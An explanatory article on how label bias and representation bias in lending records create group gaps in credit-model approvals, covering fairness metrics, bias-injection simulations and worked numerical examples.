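# Label bias and representation bias in training data as simulated sources of group disparity in credit approval

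## How a credit model learns from past loans, and how group gaps are measured

Credit scoring uses records of earlier borrowers to estimate how likely a new applicant is to repay a loan. Many lenders now make these estimates with machine learning, and the sums at stake are large. *Fairness in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann, 2021) reports that outstanding retail credit in the United States exceeded $4.1 trillion in 2020. A credit model may approve one group less often than another because the groups repay at different rates, or because the records it learned from are flawed.

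Researchers use simulations to study two faults in training data. Label bias means that errors in the recorded loan outcomes fall more heavily on one group, for example when the records mark its good borrowers as bad. Representation bias means that the people in the records differ from the people the model will score. In a simulation, the researcher adds a known amount of the fault to the data and measures how approvals change.

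### From past applications to a decision

A lender's past applications form a table with one row per applicant. Most columns hold features, which are facts the lender had when the person applied, such as income, existing debt and repayment history. One column holds the label, which is what the model has to predict. The label is either "good borrower" (positive, or 1) or "bad borrower" (negative, or 0).

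Training fits a function to this table. The function takes an applicant's features X and returns a number between 0 and 1, and training adjusts it until its outputs match the labels of past applicants with similar features as closely as possible. Kozodoi and colleagues write the result as s(X) = P(y = 1 | X), the probability of repayment given the features. The model learns who repays only from the labels, so if they are systematically wrong, a model that fits them better also reproduces the error more closely.

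In the simplest approval rule described in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025), the lender approves everyone whose score exceeds a single cutoff. A profit-seeking lender sets that cutoff according to how much it earns on a repaid loan and loses on a default. If a repaid loan earns g and a default loses L, a loan with repayment probability p earns p × g − (1 − p) × L on average, which is positive when p is greater than L / (g + L). A cutoff of 0.8 therefore suits a lender that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan. This is close to a cutoff used in practice with FICO scores, which are credit scores widely used in the United States. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) found that the common FICO cutoff of 620 for prime-rate loans corresponds to 82% of people not defaulting.

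The running example uses the cutoff of 0.8 and a protected group (the group that may be at a disadvantage, for instance because of race, sex or age) with 1,000 applicants. Their chances of repaying run evenly from 0.6 to 1.0, and a model trained on faultless records estimates each chance correctly. The average chance is 0.8, so 800 of the applicants would repay and 200 would default. Half of the applicants are above the cutoff, so the lender approves 500. Their average chance is 0.9, so 450 repay and 50 default.

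| | Would repay | Would default | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Rejected | 350 | 150 | 500 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

Even a model trained on perfect records rejects 350 good borrowers, because the features do not separate them from the 150 who would default. All 500 look like applicants with a 0.6 to 0.8 chance of repaying, and the lender loses money on average on such loans. Rejecting good borrowers therefore does not prove bias, so the analysis below focuses on how the rejections change when the records are flawed.

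### Which label the lender kept

Lenders can use two quite different labels. One is a past loan officer's decision, with approved applicants counted as good and refused applicants as bad. The other is recorded repayment.

A model trained on loan officers' decisions predicts whom the officers would have approved rather than who would have repaid. *Bias on Demand* (Baumann, Castelnovo and colleagues, 2023) lists this among the ways a prediction target can itself be biased. An officer's prejudice directly affects the labels, which don't distinguish refusals due to prejudice from refusals due to bad debts.

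Repayment is closer to what the lender wants to predict, but it is observed only for approved applicants, and someone has to define default. In the FICO data, which cover 301,536 people scored in 2003, a person was in default if they left any account unpaid for at least 90 days during the following 18 to 24 months. The default rate at a score of 620 is 18% under this definition, but Hardt and colleagues note that the chance of default on an individual new loan at that score is only about 2%. The broader definition therefore gives people with that score a bad label about nine times as often. A repayment label can also be biased if this definition captures missed payments unrelated to the new loan more often for one group than for another.

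### Label bias and representation bias

Label bias occurs, for example, when a loan officer distrusts young applicants and turns down some who would have repaid, and the lender records them as bad borrowers. The records include every applicant, with the correct income and debts, and only the labels of these rejected applicants are wrong.

Representation bias instead affects which rows are in the table. Suppose a bank has few branches in the districts where most of the protected group lives. Few members of the group then appear in its records, though those who do have the right label. If they are typical of their group, this is random under-representation. If the bank mostly reached the poorest members, this is outcome-dependent omission, meaning that a person's chance of being missing depends on their label or score. Baumann and colleagues argue that random under-representation cannot create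 a disparity alone, though it can worsen an existing one, while outcome-dependent omission can be enough to create one.

Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024), in *How to be fair?*, use two probability distributions to distinguish label bias from selection bias, their term for representation bias. P(Y, X, A) describes labels, features and group membership as they would be in a fair world, and P_D(Y, X, A) describes them in the collected data. Label bias changes some labels but leaves the mix of people the same, so P_D(X, A) = P(X, A). Under selection bias, some people are missing from the data, but the labels of those who remain are correct.

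Neither definition covers every kind of unfairness. If a group earns less because of old social barriers and therefore repays less often, an accurate record of its repayments contains no label bias in the sense used here. Baumann and colleagues call this historical bias. Whether a lender should correct for it is a moral question, and they say the answer depends on what one assumes the groups would look like without the barriers.

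### Measuring a gap

Write A = 1 for the protected group and A = 0 for the comparison group, D = 1 for an approval, and Y = 1 for someone who truly is a good borrower. Two measures need only the decisions:

- The approval gap is P(D = 1 | A = 0) − P(D = 1 | A = 1), the comparison group's approval rate minus the protected group's. Demographic parity requires it to be zero.
- The disparate impact ratio is P(D = 1 | A = 1) / P(D = 1 | A = 0), the same two rates as a fraction. Under the "80% rule" from US discrimination law, a ratio of 0.8 or less is a sign of disparate impact.

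Two more rates need the true labels as well, and each group has its own:

- The true positive rate, P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A), is the share of good borrowers whom the lender approves.
- The false positive rate, P(D = 1 | Y = 0, A), is the share of bad borrowers whom the lender approves.

Hardt and colleagues defined two fairness criteria using true and false positive rates. Equal opportunity requires the true positive rate to be the same in both groups, so that people who would pay back a loan have the same chance of getting one in either group. Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates.

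In the running example, the approval rate is 500/1,000, or 50%. The true positive rate is 450/800 = 0.5625, and the false positive rate is 50/200 = 0.25. A comparison group whose repayment chances also run evenly from 0.6 to 1.0 has the same rates, whatever its size. So the approval gap is zero, the disparate impact ratio is 1, and the lender satisfies both equal opportunity and equalized odds.

The *FairBank case*, a fictional teaching example, gives figures for a lender that satisfies none of them. The bank's model does not use race and applies the same cutoff to everyone. The bank checks the model against an earlier experiment in which it lent to every applicant in a random sample, so it knows who repaid even among people the model would have refused.

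| | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 271 of 502 (54%) | 159 of 498 (32%) |
| True positive rate | 245 of 297 (0.82) | 136 of 195 (0.70) |
| False positive rate | 26 of 205 (0.13) | 23 of 303 (0.08) |
| Share of all applicants misjudged | 78 of 502 (16%) | 82 of 498 (16%) |

In the story, the approval gap is 22 percentage points and the disparate impact ratio is 0.59. The overall error rate is the same for both groups, but it combines wrongful refusals with wrongful approvals. The model refuses 30% of the Black applicants who would have repaid and 18% of the White applicants who would have repaid.

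The case's head of analytics also treats the lower false positive rate for Black applicants as a disadvantage to them, since fewer of their bad risks get a loan. That reading is open to doubt because, as Kozodoi and colleagues point out, both errors can hurt the borrower. A good borrower who is refused a loan misses a chance to improve their position, but someone who gets a loan they cannot repay ends up in debt and finds it harder to borrow later, which can be the greater harm. Kozodoi and colleagues therefore prefer equalized odds to demographic parity in lending. If one group has a higher default rate, forcing equal approval rates means that more of its members end up with loans that go bad.

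Hardt and colleagues have two further objections to demographic parity. A lender could meet it by approving qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as the approval rates match. And if the groups repay at different rates, even a perfect predictor, which approves every good borrower and nobody else, violates it. But one can compute the approval gap without knowing who would have repaid, whereas a true positive rate is only as reliable as the labels used to calculate it. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, consider the approval gap especially useful in fields such as credit, where trustworthy labels are hard to get.

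### Why the records cannot settle where a gap comes from

All of these measures can show a disparity even when the records contain no errors. Suppose the comparison group's chances of repayment in the running example ran evenly from 0.7 to 1.0, with nothing else changed. The group's base rate, the share of its members with a positive label, would be 85%, against 80% for the protected group. With the same cutoff of 0.8, the lender would approve two thirds of the comparison group and half of the protected group. The disparate impact ratio would be 0.75, which fails the 80% rule. The comparison group would have a true positive rate of 0.71, against 0.56 for the protected group, and a false positive rate of 0.44, against 0.25. A 5-point difference in repayment would produce a 17-point difference in approvals because the cutoff falls at a different point in each group's range.

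In real lending data, nobody knows the true chances of repayment, and the same records can be consistent with several explanations. The German Credit data, a widely used and widely criticised benchmark, cover 1,000 loan applicants. According to Ceccon and colleagues, 72.8% of the applicants over 25 have the label "good", against 57.9% of those aged 25 or under. The younger applicants may really have been worse risks. If the two age groups were equally good, the younger group's rate would still fall from 72.8% to 57.9% if about 21% of its good borrowers had been marked as bad, or if every label were right but about 49% of its good borrowers were missing from the data. These calculations show only what is possible, not how the data came about. The right approvals would differ under each explanation, even though all three would produce the same two base rates.

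Detailed features do not necessarily help. Hardt and colleagues proved this for a related question by constructing two imaginary worlds. In the first, repayment is correlated with race, and the most accurate score combines a measure of financial activity with race itself or a proxy for race (a feature that predicts group membership, such as the languages a person speaks at home). This score looks like racial profiling. In the second world, repayment depends only on wealth, which differs by race, and the most accurate score is wealth, which does not obviously discriminate. But repayment, race and the most accurate score have the same joint distribution in both worlds, so no test that uses only those three quantities can distinguish the two worlds. Examining all the features at once does not help either without assumptions about what causes what. The proof also assumes that the repayment labels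 are correct, which a real lender cannot count on.

As FairBank did, a lender could gain some of the missing knowledge by lending to a random sample of applicants, including those who look unlikely to repay. FairBank's finance chief remembers the proposal as "one hard sell".

### What a simulation adds

In a simulation, the researcher first decides which borrowers are good, then makes a faulty copy of the records, trains a model on the copy and compares its decisions with the original records. Legast, Calders and Fouss (2026) explain in *No evaluation without fair representation* that simulation is useful because judging a model properly requires labels that perfectly capture the fair world, which nobody can obtain in practice.

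Researchers can simulate applicants' true creditworthiness. In the loan simulation of *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (2026), each applicant has a salary, a city zone and a hidden score, and the applicant's true label is good if the score passes a threshold. The program then derives a separate, observed label from the true one. Researchers can set how much disadvantage affects applicants' real circumstances and how much affects only their records, so they can introduce one kind of bias and leave the rest at zero. *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers* (Inácio, Kokkinogenis and colleagues, 2025) uses an agent-based model, which simulates a loan application process person by person for two demographic groups. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) describes a simulated lender that accumulates data on accepted applicants, and a separate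 sample that represents all would-be borrowers.

Other researchers use a method called bias injection, in which they treat a real data set as the truth and then alter part of it by a known amount. They set some records aside before making any changes and test the trained model on them. Ceccon and colleagues state that their test sets are unbiased only in that they are random samples of the original data, so they keep any faults it had. Legast and colleagues looked for data in which the groups already had nearly equal outcomes, and ended up using students' results instead of data on borrowers. Such an experiment can measure the harm done by an added fault, but not the harm from faults already in the data.

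The running example avoids this doubt because the simulation defines which 800 borrowers are good. A model trained on flawless records approves 500 of the 1,000 applicants, and 450 of those repay. If the lender keeps the same applicants and cutoff but trains the model on a flawed copy of the records, and it approves fewer people, the flaws cause the entire difference.

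## How a simulation introduces each bias separately

Making the flawed copy takes a few steps, and their order matters:

1. Choose or generate records, and treat their labels as correct.
2. Set some of them aside as a clean test set, which stays unaltered.
3. Inject one bias into the other records at a known strength.
4. Train a model on the altered records.
5. Compare the model's decisions on the clean test set with the correct labels.
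6. Repeat with new random seeds, and then at other strengths.

A simulation has to split the data into training and test sets before it injects bias into the training set. Otherwise the test set would contain the same errors as the training data, and a model that reproduced them would look accurate. *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2022) presents a software library for this procedure.

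A clean test set can still contain wrong labels. In Akpinar and colleagues' main experiments, the program uses a fixed rule to decide who is positive, then flips 40% of all labels at random in both groups, including in the test set. Every label is equally likely to be flipped, so these errors are noise rather than bias. The researchers focus on how often a model agrees with the best possible rule, because the theoretical result they are testing gives the conditions under which a model can recover that rule.

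Akpinar and colleagues run the whole simulation 50 times at each setting, drawing new data for every run, because injecting bias involves chance. If a program marks each of 800 good borrowers as bad with probability 0.2, it marks 160 on average, but the number falls between about 138 and 182 in 95% of runs, and different borrowers are affected each time.

### Two ways to corrupt labels

The simplest method picks some of the protected group's good borrowers at random and records them as bad. Ceccon and colleagues control it with the flip rate f, the share of the group's true positives that end up with a negative label:

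f = P(recorded label = 0 | true label = 1, A = 1)

In the running example, a flip rate f of 0.2 gives 160 of the protected group's 800 good borrowers a bad label, and the group's base rate falls from 80% to 64%. An applicant whose true chance of repaying is p now appears to have a chance of (1 − f) × p, so 0.9 becomes 0.72. Favier and colleagues proved a more general version, in which a share g of bad borrowers is also recorded as good. The recorded chance of repaying is then (1 − f) × p + g × (1 − p), which is always a straight line when plotted against p.

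The second method needs a numerical score, such as an exam grade or a hidden measure of creditworthiness, which becomes a label once the program applies a cutoff. The researcher takes points off the protected group's scores first. Legast and colleagues use this formula:

S_b = S − β × A × scale + N

Here S is the correct score, S_b is the biased one, and A is 1 for the protected group and 0 for everyone else. The scale is half the difference between the lowest and highest scores, β sets the strength of the bias from 0 to 1, and N is random noise. Suppose grades run from 0 to 20 and the pass mark is 10. The scale is then 10, and setting β to 0.3 lowers the score of each member of the protected group by 3 points. Ignoring the noise, everyone in the group who earned at least 10 but less than 13 is now recorded as failing.

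Random flips mislabel outstanding borrowers as often as borderline ones, as when a loan officer turns away some young applicants whatever their merits. A penalty mislabels people just above the cutoff, as when a loan officer asks a little more of every young applicant. Baumann and colleagues also use a penalty, to represent bank clerks who are stricter with women about repayment deadlines, which makes women's recorded repayment look worse than their creditworthiness.

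The straight-line formula does not apply to the penalty, because Favier and colleagues assume that the chance of a wrong label depends only on a person's true label and group. Under a penalty, that chance also depends on the person's features, since a good borrower with a high income is less likely to be near the cutoff.

### Three ways to leave people out

Random removal deletes a share u of the protected group's rows, regardless of their other values. If u is 0.5, 400 good borrowers and 100 bad ones remain in the running example. The group is half the size, but its base rate is still 80%.

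Removal can also depend on a score. Legast and colleagues simulate what they call self-selection by making low-scoring members of the protected group more likely to be removed. Their example is a job in a male-dominated field, where women with lower qualifications are less likely to apply than similarly qualified men. The women who remain in the data are therefore better qualified than the average for their group. Baumann and colleagues do the reverse, keeping the members of the protected group with the lowest salaries. Both papers use the symbol p_u, but Legast and colleagues define it as the share removed, so a higher value means more bias, while Baumann and colleagues define it as the size of the remaining group relative to the majority, so a higher value means less bias.

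Removing people by salary, which is one of the model's inputs, changes how many high earners the records contain, but it doesn't change the proportion of good borrowers among people with the same salary and city zone. Removing people by a hidden score can change that proportion.

The third method looks at the label itself. Akpinar and colleagues delete each positive member of the minority group with a fixed probability and keep all the negative ones. The effect is easiest to express in odds, the chance of repaying divided by the chance of defaulting. Favier and colleagues showed that this kind of removal multiplies everyone's odds by the same number:

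recorded odds = true odds × P(kept | good borrower) / P(kept | bad borrower)

If half of the protected group's good borrowers are missing, the multiplier on the odds of repaying is 0.5. An applicant with a 0.9 chance of repaying has odds of 9, which fall to 4.5, or a chance of 0.82. Random removal keeps good and bad borrowers at the same rate, so its multiplier is 1 and only the number of rows changes.

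In the running example, deleting half of the good borrowers leaves 400 good and 200 bad, a base rate of 67%. Marking one sixth of the good borrowers as bad gives the same base rate. But a model that fits the group's records closely would learn different things from the two copies:

| True chance of repaying | Chance in the records if one sixth of good borrowers are marked bad | Chance in the records if half of good borrowers are missing |
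|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| 1.0 | 0.83 | 1.00 |

Flipping labels makes even a person who is certain to repay appear to have a one-in-six chance of defaulting. Removing good borrowers from the records cannot have this effect, because everyone with that person's features repaid, including the few who remain.

Legast and colleagues also test a harsher version that they call malicious selection. It deletes positive examples from the protected group and negative examples from the comparison group at the same rate, as someone might to make the groups look as different as possible.

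### Moving one dial at a time

To separate the effects of two faults, a researcher makes a grid of data sets and trains a model on each. A small grid for the protected group in the running example looks like this:

| | No labels flipped | 20% of good borrowers marked bad |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody removed | 800 good, 200 bad (80% good) | 640 good, 360 bad (64% good) |
| Half removed at random | 400 good, 100 bad (80% good) | 320 good, 180 bad (64% good) |

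Comparing the models in the top row shows the effect of label bias alone, and comparing those in the left-hand column shows the effect of removal alone. The model in the bottom right cell was trained on data with both faults. If its approval gap is larger than the sum of the two separate effects, the faults make each other worse.

Ceccon and colleagues first leave the labels unchanged and remove 0%, 20%, 80% or 100% of the disadvantaged group from the training data. Then they keep the whole group and flip 0%, 20%, 80% or 100% of its positive labels. Finally, they combine flipping 0% or 20% of those labels with removing none or all of the group. When they remove the whole group, the model learns only from the other group, but the test set still contains both. They test no values between 20% and 80%, so the results cannot show where in that range a model starts to go wrong.

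Legast and colleagues use a finer scale, with ten versions of each data set at strengths from 0 to 1, but they inject only one kind of bias at a time. They apply the label penalty afresh at each strength, whereas removal is cumulative, so anyone removed at one strength is also missing at every higher one. Removal also shrinks the training set, which can harm a model regardless of who is removed, so they checked the effect of size separately.

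The same parameter value can mean very different amounts of bias in different simulations. A flip rate of 0.2 mislabels a fifth of the group's good borrowers. A penalty with β at 0.2 lowers scores by a tenth of their full range, and the number of people it mislabels depends on how many are just above the cutoff. In Baumann and colleagues' charts, the penalty ranges from 0 to 9 in the units of their own score. Comparing the studies would first require calculating what share of labels each setting corrupts.

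To simulate label bias, Akpinar and colleagues hold the label error rate at 40% for the majority and vary it from 0% to 45% for the minority. The setting without label bias is therefore 40%, where both groups have the same error rate. At 0%, the minority's labels are much more accurate than the majority's.

### Generating borrowers from equations

Wick, Panda and Tristan, in *Unlocking Fairness*, were early in varying the type and amount of bias in simulated data. Baumann and colleagues' generator, also called Bias on Demand, builds each person from a few equations. In the version for loans, with the notation slightly simplified, they are:

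- Group: A = 1 with probability p_A, otherwise 0.
- Salary: R = −h_R × A + noise. The noise follows a gamma distribution, which has no negative values and a long upper tail.
- City zone: Q is a whole number from 0 to K, drawn from a binomial distribution with probability sigmoid(−(a × R − h_Q × A)). The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A lower salary makes a high zone number more likely, and high numbers count against the applicant.
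- Creditworthiness: S = α_R × R − α_Q × Q − h_Y × A + noise.
- True label: Y = 1 if S is above a cutoff.
- Recorded label: 1 if S − m_Y × A + noise is above the same cutoff.

The h dials control historical bias, which changes people's real circumstances, and m_Y controls label bias. To study label bias alone, the researchers set the h dials to 0 and raise m_Y. Salary, zone and true creditworthiness are then unrelated to group, so all the disparity in the records comes from the labelling. They train a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on the recorded labels and test it on the true ones.

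The results are harder to interpret because the cutoff is the average of the penalised scores, so it falls as the penalty rises. If half of the applicants belong to the protected group and the penalty is 2 points, the cutoff falls by 1 point, and more people in both groups count as truly good borrowers. A change in approval rates between two settings is therefore partly due to a change in how many applicants are truly good borrowers.

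Other researchers have adapted the generator. *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* uses the same equations for its loan applicants. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) replaces the penalty with random flips and adds a 10% chance of error to every label in both groups.

The equations are simple enough to understand completely, but they leave out much of the detail in a lender's file. *Introducing a Family of Synthetic Datasets for Research on Bias* (Blanzeisky, Cunningham and Kennedy, 2021) adds more of that detail. Its largest dataset has 37,607 simulated residential mortgage applicants, with Irish locations and details such as occupation, income, household type and the ratio of the loan to the value of the house. Smaller versions have 13,231 and 3,493 applicants. A cutoff on a credit risk score separates good borrowers from the rest, and a cutoff on age defines the younger, disadvantaged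 group.

The settings in this data set do not match label bias or representation bias very well. Moving the age cutoff changes both the size of the protected group and who is in it. Raising the cutoff from 25 to 30 adds people in their late twenties, who may have higher incomes, so this is not random under-representation. Moving the score cutoff changes how many people count as good borrowers in both groups, and a third setting adds noise to everyone's score. A logistic regression (a standard model that adds up weighted features) trained on the medium-sized version already fails the 80% rule. To study label bias here, a researcher would still have to flip labels in one group and keep the originals for testing.

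A newer approach matches generated applicants to published statistics. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) describes 10,000 such applicants whose overall make-up is within 1.5% of targets taken from the Palestine Monetary Authority's figures. In one version, a direct penalty for gender subtracts 0.6 from the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by 0.55 and would reduce a chance of 0.8 to 0.69. Another version applies the same penalty to people over 55. The official figures count accounts and credit facilities by categories such as gender, age and district. They make the mix of applicants more realistic, but they do not record who repays, so the researchers' equations still determine that.

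### Adding a fault to real records

Real records contain realistic relationships between features that nobody had to invent. Even so, Akpinar and colleagues strongly recommend using their tool only with synthetic data, unless the user thoroughly understands the biases in the real data. They allow that a practitioner might still learn something by adding more of a known bias and watching the trend, if it is reasonable to extrapolate from the added bias to the bias already present.

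Ceccon and colleagues inject bias into seven real data sets, five of them tables and two of them collections of medical images. Only one, German Credit, is about loans. The others cover subjects such as income, employment, reoffending and skin conditions. On each table, the researchers train a logistic regression, a random forest and a support vector classifier, which fits the boundary that best separates the two labels. On the images, they train neural networks. They split most data sets into 80% for training, 10% for validation (choosing between versions of a model) and 10% for testing, and inject bias into the training and validation data. They repeat each experiment ten times with different seeds.

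A small effect of either bias on young loan applicants would be hard to see in the German Credit experiment, which has only ten repetitions and a test set of about 100 applicants. About 19 of these applicants are aged 25 or under, and about 11 of those have a good label, so changing the decision for one of the 11 moves the younger group's true positive rate by about 9 percentage points. With no bias injected, the gap in true positive rates between the age groups averages 0.07, with a standard deviation of 0.13 across the repetitions.

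The researchers' "unbiased" test sets are random samples of the original data, in which the disadvantaged group always has the lower base rate, sometimes by a wide margin. In the Adult data set, 31% of men but 11% of women earn more than $50,000. At a flip rate of 0, the researchers have added no errors, but the original labels may still be wrong. Suppose the difference between the age groups in German Credit came entirely from mislabelled young borrowers. Flipping 20% of the group's remaining positive labels would raise the share of its good borrowers labelled bad from about 21% to about 36%, and the original 21% would still be labelled bad in the test set.

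To avoid this problem, Legast and colleagues use student records with much smaller differences between the groups:

| Data set | People | Protected group | Share of all people | Difference in pass rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 649 | Boys | 41% | 5.7 points |
| StudentBalanced | 532 | Boys | 50% | 0 |
| OULADstem | 7,040 | Men | 82% | 2.5 points |
| OULADsocial | 7,632 | Men | 12% | 2.6 points |

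The first two come from a school course in Portuguese, and the other two from online courses at the Open University. Boys and men are the protected group because they pass slightly less often. The Open University results are only categories such as "pass" and "fail", so the researchers gave each category a number before applying the penalty. They also used more noise there, because otherwise everyone in a category would cross the cutoff at the same moment.

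The researchers train a neural network, a decision tree and a random forest, and take their main results from the random forest, which was the most accurate and stable. They divide the data into ten parts for label bias and five for selection bias, and use each part once as the test set. The division stays the same at every bias strength.

The low disparity makes it more plausible that the labels are fair, but doesn't prove it. Pass rates could also be equal if boys did better work than girls but teachers marked them more harshly. To make StudentBalanced, the researchers randomly removed girls who had passed until both groups had the same size and the same number of passes, which works out to 117 girls removed. Removing people because of their label is outcome-dependent omission, but the researchers used it here to produce the "fair" data.

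Pombal, Cruz and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions*, avoided the unknown history of real groups by inventing the groups. They took more than 500,000 applications to open an account at a large European bank and added a column that assigned each applicant to group A or B. For the baseline, they assigned applicants at random with equal probability, so the group had no connection with fraud or with any feature, except by chance. They then made the assignment depend on the label, so that fraud was two or four times as common in one group as in the other. They repeated the process with ten different random columns for each condition.

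The model predicts fraud rather than repayment, but the same method would work with loan records. The drawback is that a group assigned by coin flip has no proxies unless the researcher adds them, whereas some combination of address, job and income might reveal membership in a real group.

### What it takes to call the starting data fair

Favier and colleagues call their approach the fair world framework. Some fairness criterion holds in the fair world, and a good model is one whose predictions would be accurate there. The researcher has to assume both the criterion and the process that distorted the data, and they consider two criteria:

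- Statistical parity: the label is independent of the group, so both groups have the same base rate.
- "We're All Equal": the label is independent of the group among people with the same features. Base rates can differ if the features do.

Suppose 85% of the comparison group and 80% of the protected group repay, and the whole difference comes from income. These records could be a good starting point by the second criterion, but they are already biased by the first, so a researcher who injects label errors is adding another bias. Legast and colleagues chose their data by the first criterion, although, confusingly, they call the assumption "We Are All Equal" too.

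In *Bias on Demand*, Baumann and colleagues describe a bank that notices a difference in repayment between men and women. The difference might reflect a real gap in creditworthiness caused by structural discrimination, or the records might be a skewed measure of equal creditworthiness. The generator has a separate parameter for each case, h_Y for the first and m_Y for the second, but both subtract a fixed amount from women's scores. *ProbLog4Fairness* therefore treats the two as mathematically equivalent and combines them in one parameter. The training records can look the same in both cases, but the labels the researcher uses for testing include the penalty only in the first. If a model rejects a woman whose score is above the cutoff only without the penalty, the rejection counts as correct in the first case and wrongful in the second.

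The right test depends partly on a moral judgement. In *Investigating Bias with a Synthetic Data Generator*, an earlier paper by much of the same team, Castelnovo, Crupi and colleagues (2022) connect this judgement with the point in life at which one assumes people to be equal. The earlier that point is, the fewer of their later differences count as legitimate. Someone who assumes that men and women have equal potential at birth may see a woman's lower salary as a bias that the fair world would not contain. Someone who takes applicants as they are on the day they apply would leave that salary in the "correct" data and would call a model fair if it used the salary accurately.

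## How biased labels lower a group's approval rate

When a lender's records mark some of a group's good borrowers as bad, a model trained on those records underestimates how likely the group's members are to repay. The lender applies its usual cutoff to these low scores and rejects some applicants it would otherwise have approved. The number rejected this way depends on how many labels are wrong, and it is larger when the cutoff is strict or when the model can distinguish the group's members from other applicants.

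### The effective cutoff

With random flips at a rate f, a member of the protected group whose true chance of repaying is p appears in the records to have a chance of (1 − f) × p. A model that can identify the group's members learns this lower figure as their score. The lender approves an applicant whose score is above its cutoff t:

(1 − f) × p > t

Dividing both sides by 1 − f gives:

p > t / (1 − f)

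The effective cutoff on the true chance of repaying is therefore t / (1 − f) for the protected group and t for everyone else. *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) makes a similar point about biased labels in general: a single cutoff on the scores amounts to a different cutoff on the true outcome for each group.

In the running example, a flip rate of 0.1 raises the cutoff for the protected group from 0.8 to 0.889. The applicants' chances are evenly spread from 0.6 to 1.0. For an effective cutoff c, the approval rate is therefore (1 − c) / 0.4, the true positive rate is (1 − c²) / 0.64, and the false positive rate is (1 − c)² / 0.16.

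| Flip rate | Effective cutoff | Approval rate | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 50% | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 0.842 | 39% | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| 0.10 | 0.889 | 28% | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| 0.15 | 0.941 | 15% | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| 0.20 | 1.000 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

At a flip rate of 0.1, the records contain 80 wrong labels, but 188 good borrowers lose their loans because the model lowers the score of everyone in the group, including people whose labels are correct. If the comparison group's labels are accurate, its approval rate stays at 50%, which leaves an approval gap of 22 percentage points. Even a flip rate of 0.05 lowers the disparate impact ratio to 0.79, which fails the 80% rule.

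The lender also approves fewer people who would default, but if it earns 1 on each repaid loan and loses 4 on each default, its profit from the group still falls from 250 to about 201.

Elkan and Noto (2008) proved in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* that the learned score is a constant multiple of the true chance. They were studying a different problem, in which a database lists some but not all proteins of a certain kind, so a protein's absence does not show that it is of another kind. To illustrate the result, they generated 500 positive and 1,000 negative points and labelled only a fifth of the positives as positive, which corresponds to a flip rate of 0.8. They trained a logistic regression on these labels and divided its scores by an estimate of the constant. The resulting decisions agreed closely with those of a model trained on all the correct labels, at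 least in the region where most of the points lay.

Multiplying every score by the same constant does not change their order, so the model still ranks the protected group's applicants correctly among themselves. In *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015) proved that the ranking is also preserved when labels are wrong in both directions, and that every cutoff on the true chances corresponds to one on the corrupted scores. A lender that knew the flip rate was 0.1 could use a cutoff of 0.72 for the protected group and approve the same 500 people as before.

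The order of applicants across groups does change. A protected applicant with a 0.95 chance of repaying gets a score of 0.855, below the score of a comparison applicant whose chance is 0.86. Checking how well the model ranks applicants within each group will not reveal this to the lender.

### Why strict cutoffs magnify small errors

If a fraction f of a group's good borrowers are mislabeled, even someone who is certain to repay gets a score of only 1 − f. Once f reaches 1 − t, where t is the lender's cutoff, nobody in the group can pass. This happens when 50% of the group's good borrowers are mislabeled if the cutoff is 0.5, 20% if it is 0.8, and 10% if it is 0.9.

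Below that limit, the share of approvals lost follows a simple rule in the running example. Recall that a lender that earns g on a repaid loan and loses L on a default sets its cutoff at L / (g + L). If the cutoff is somewhere in the applicants' range, the share of the group's approvals that disappears is:

(L / g) × f / (1 − f)

A lender that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan has a cutoff of 0.8. At that cutoff, when the flip rate is small, each percentage point of it removes slightly more than 4% of the group's approvals. A flip rate of 0.1 removes 44% of approvals at a cutoff of 0.8, 26% at 0.7, and all of them at 0.9.

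The rule depends on the applicants' chances being evenly spread. Suppose instead that every applicant who deserves a loan has a 0.95 chance of repaying. A flip rate of 0.1 would lower their scores only to 0.855, so a lender with a cutoff of 0.8 would still approve them all. A flip rate of 0.16 would lower their scores to just under 0.8, and the lender would turn them all down.

Blum and Stangl (2019) describe a sudden collapse of this kind in *Recovering from Biased Data*. In their setup, the best possible rule is wrong about a fixed share of both the people it accepts and the people it rejects in each group, so everyone it accepts has the same chance of being a true positive. As the flip rate rises, a model that minimises errors keeps accepting these people until more than half of them have a negative label, and then it rejects the entire group. If a third of the people accepted by the best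 rule are true negatives, the collapse comes when the flip rate passes 25%. With more varied applicants, as in the running example, approvals decline gradually.

When the cutoff is strict, label errors can lower a group's approval rate even if good and bad labels are equally likely to be wrong. Menon and colleagues showed that a cutoff of 0.5 still gives the right decisions despite such errors. A cutoff of 0.8 does not. Suppose that a tenth of the protected group's good borrowers are labelled bad and a tenth of its bad borrowers are labelled good. An applicant whose true chance of repaying is p then has a recorded chance of 0.8 × p + 0.1. Scoring 0.8 therefore requires a true chance of 0.875, and the group's approval rate falls from 50% to 31%. Careless record-keeping for one group could thus reduce its approvals even if no one is prejudiced against it.

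### When the model cannot identify the group

So far the model has known who belongs to the protected group. If the lender leaves that out of the inputs, the model can still use proxies, such as an address or a type of job. Let q be the share of protected-group members among applicants with the same features. If people with the same features repay equally often in both groups, the model learns:

(1 − f × q) × p

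When q is 1, this is the formula for a model that can identify the group. When q is 0, the wrong labels have no effect. When q is between 0 and 1, the model spreads the penalty over everyone with similar features, regardless of group.

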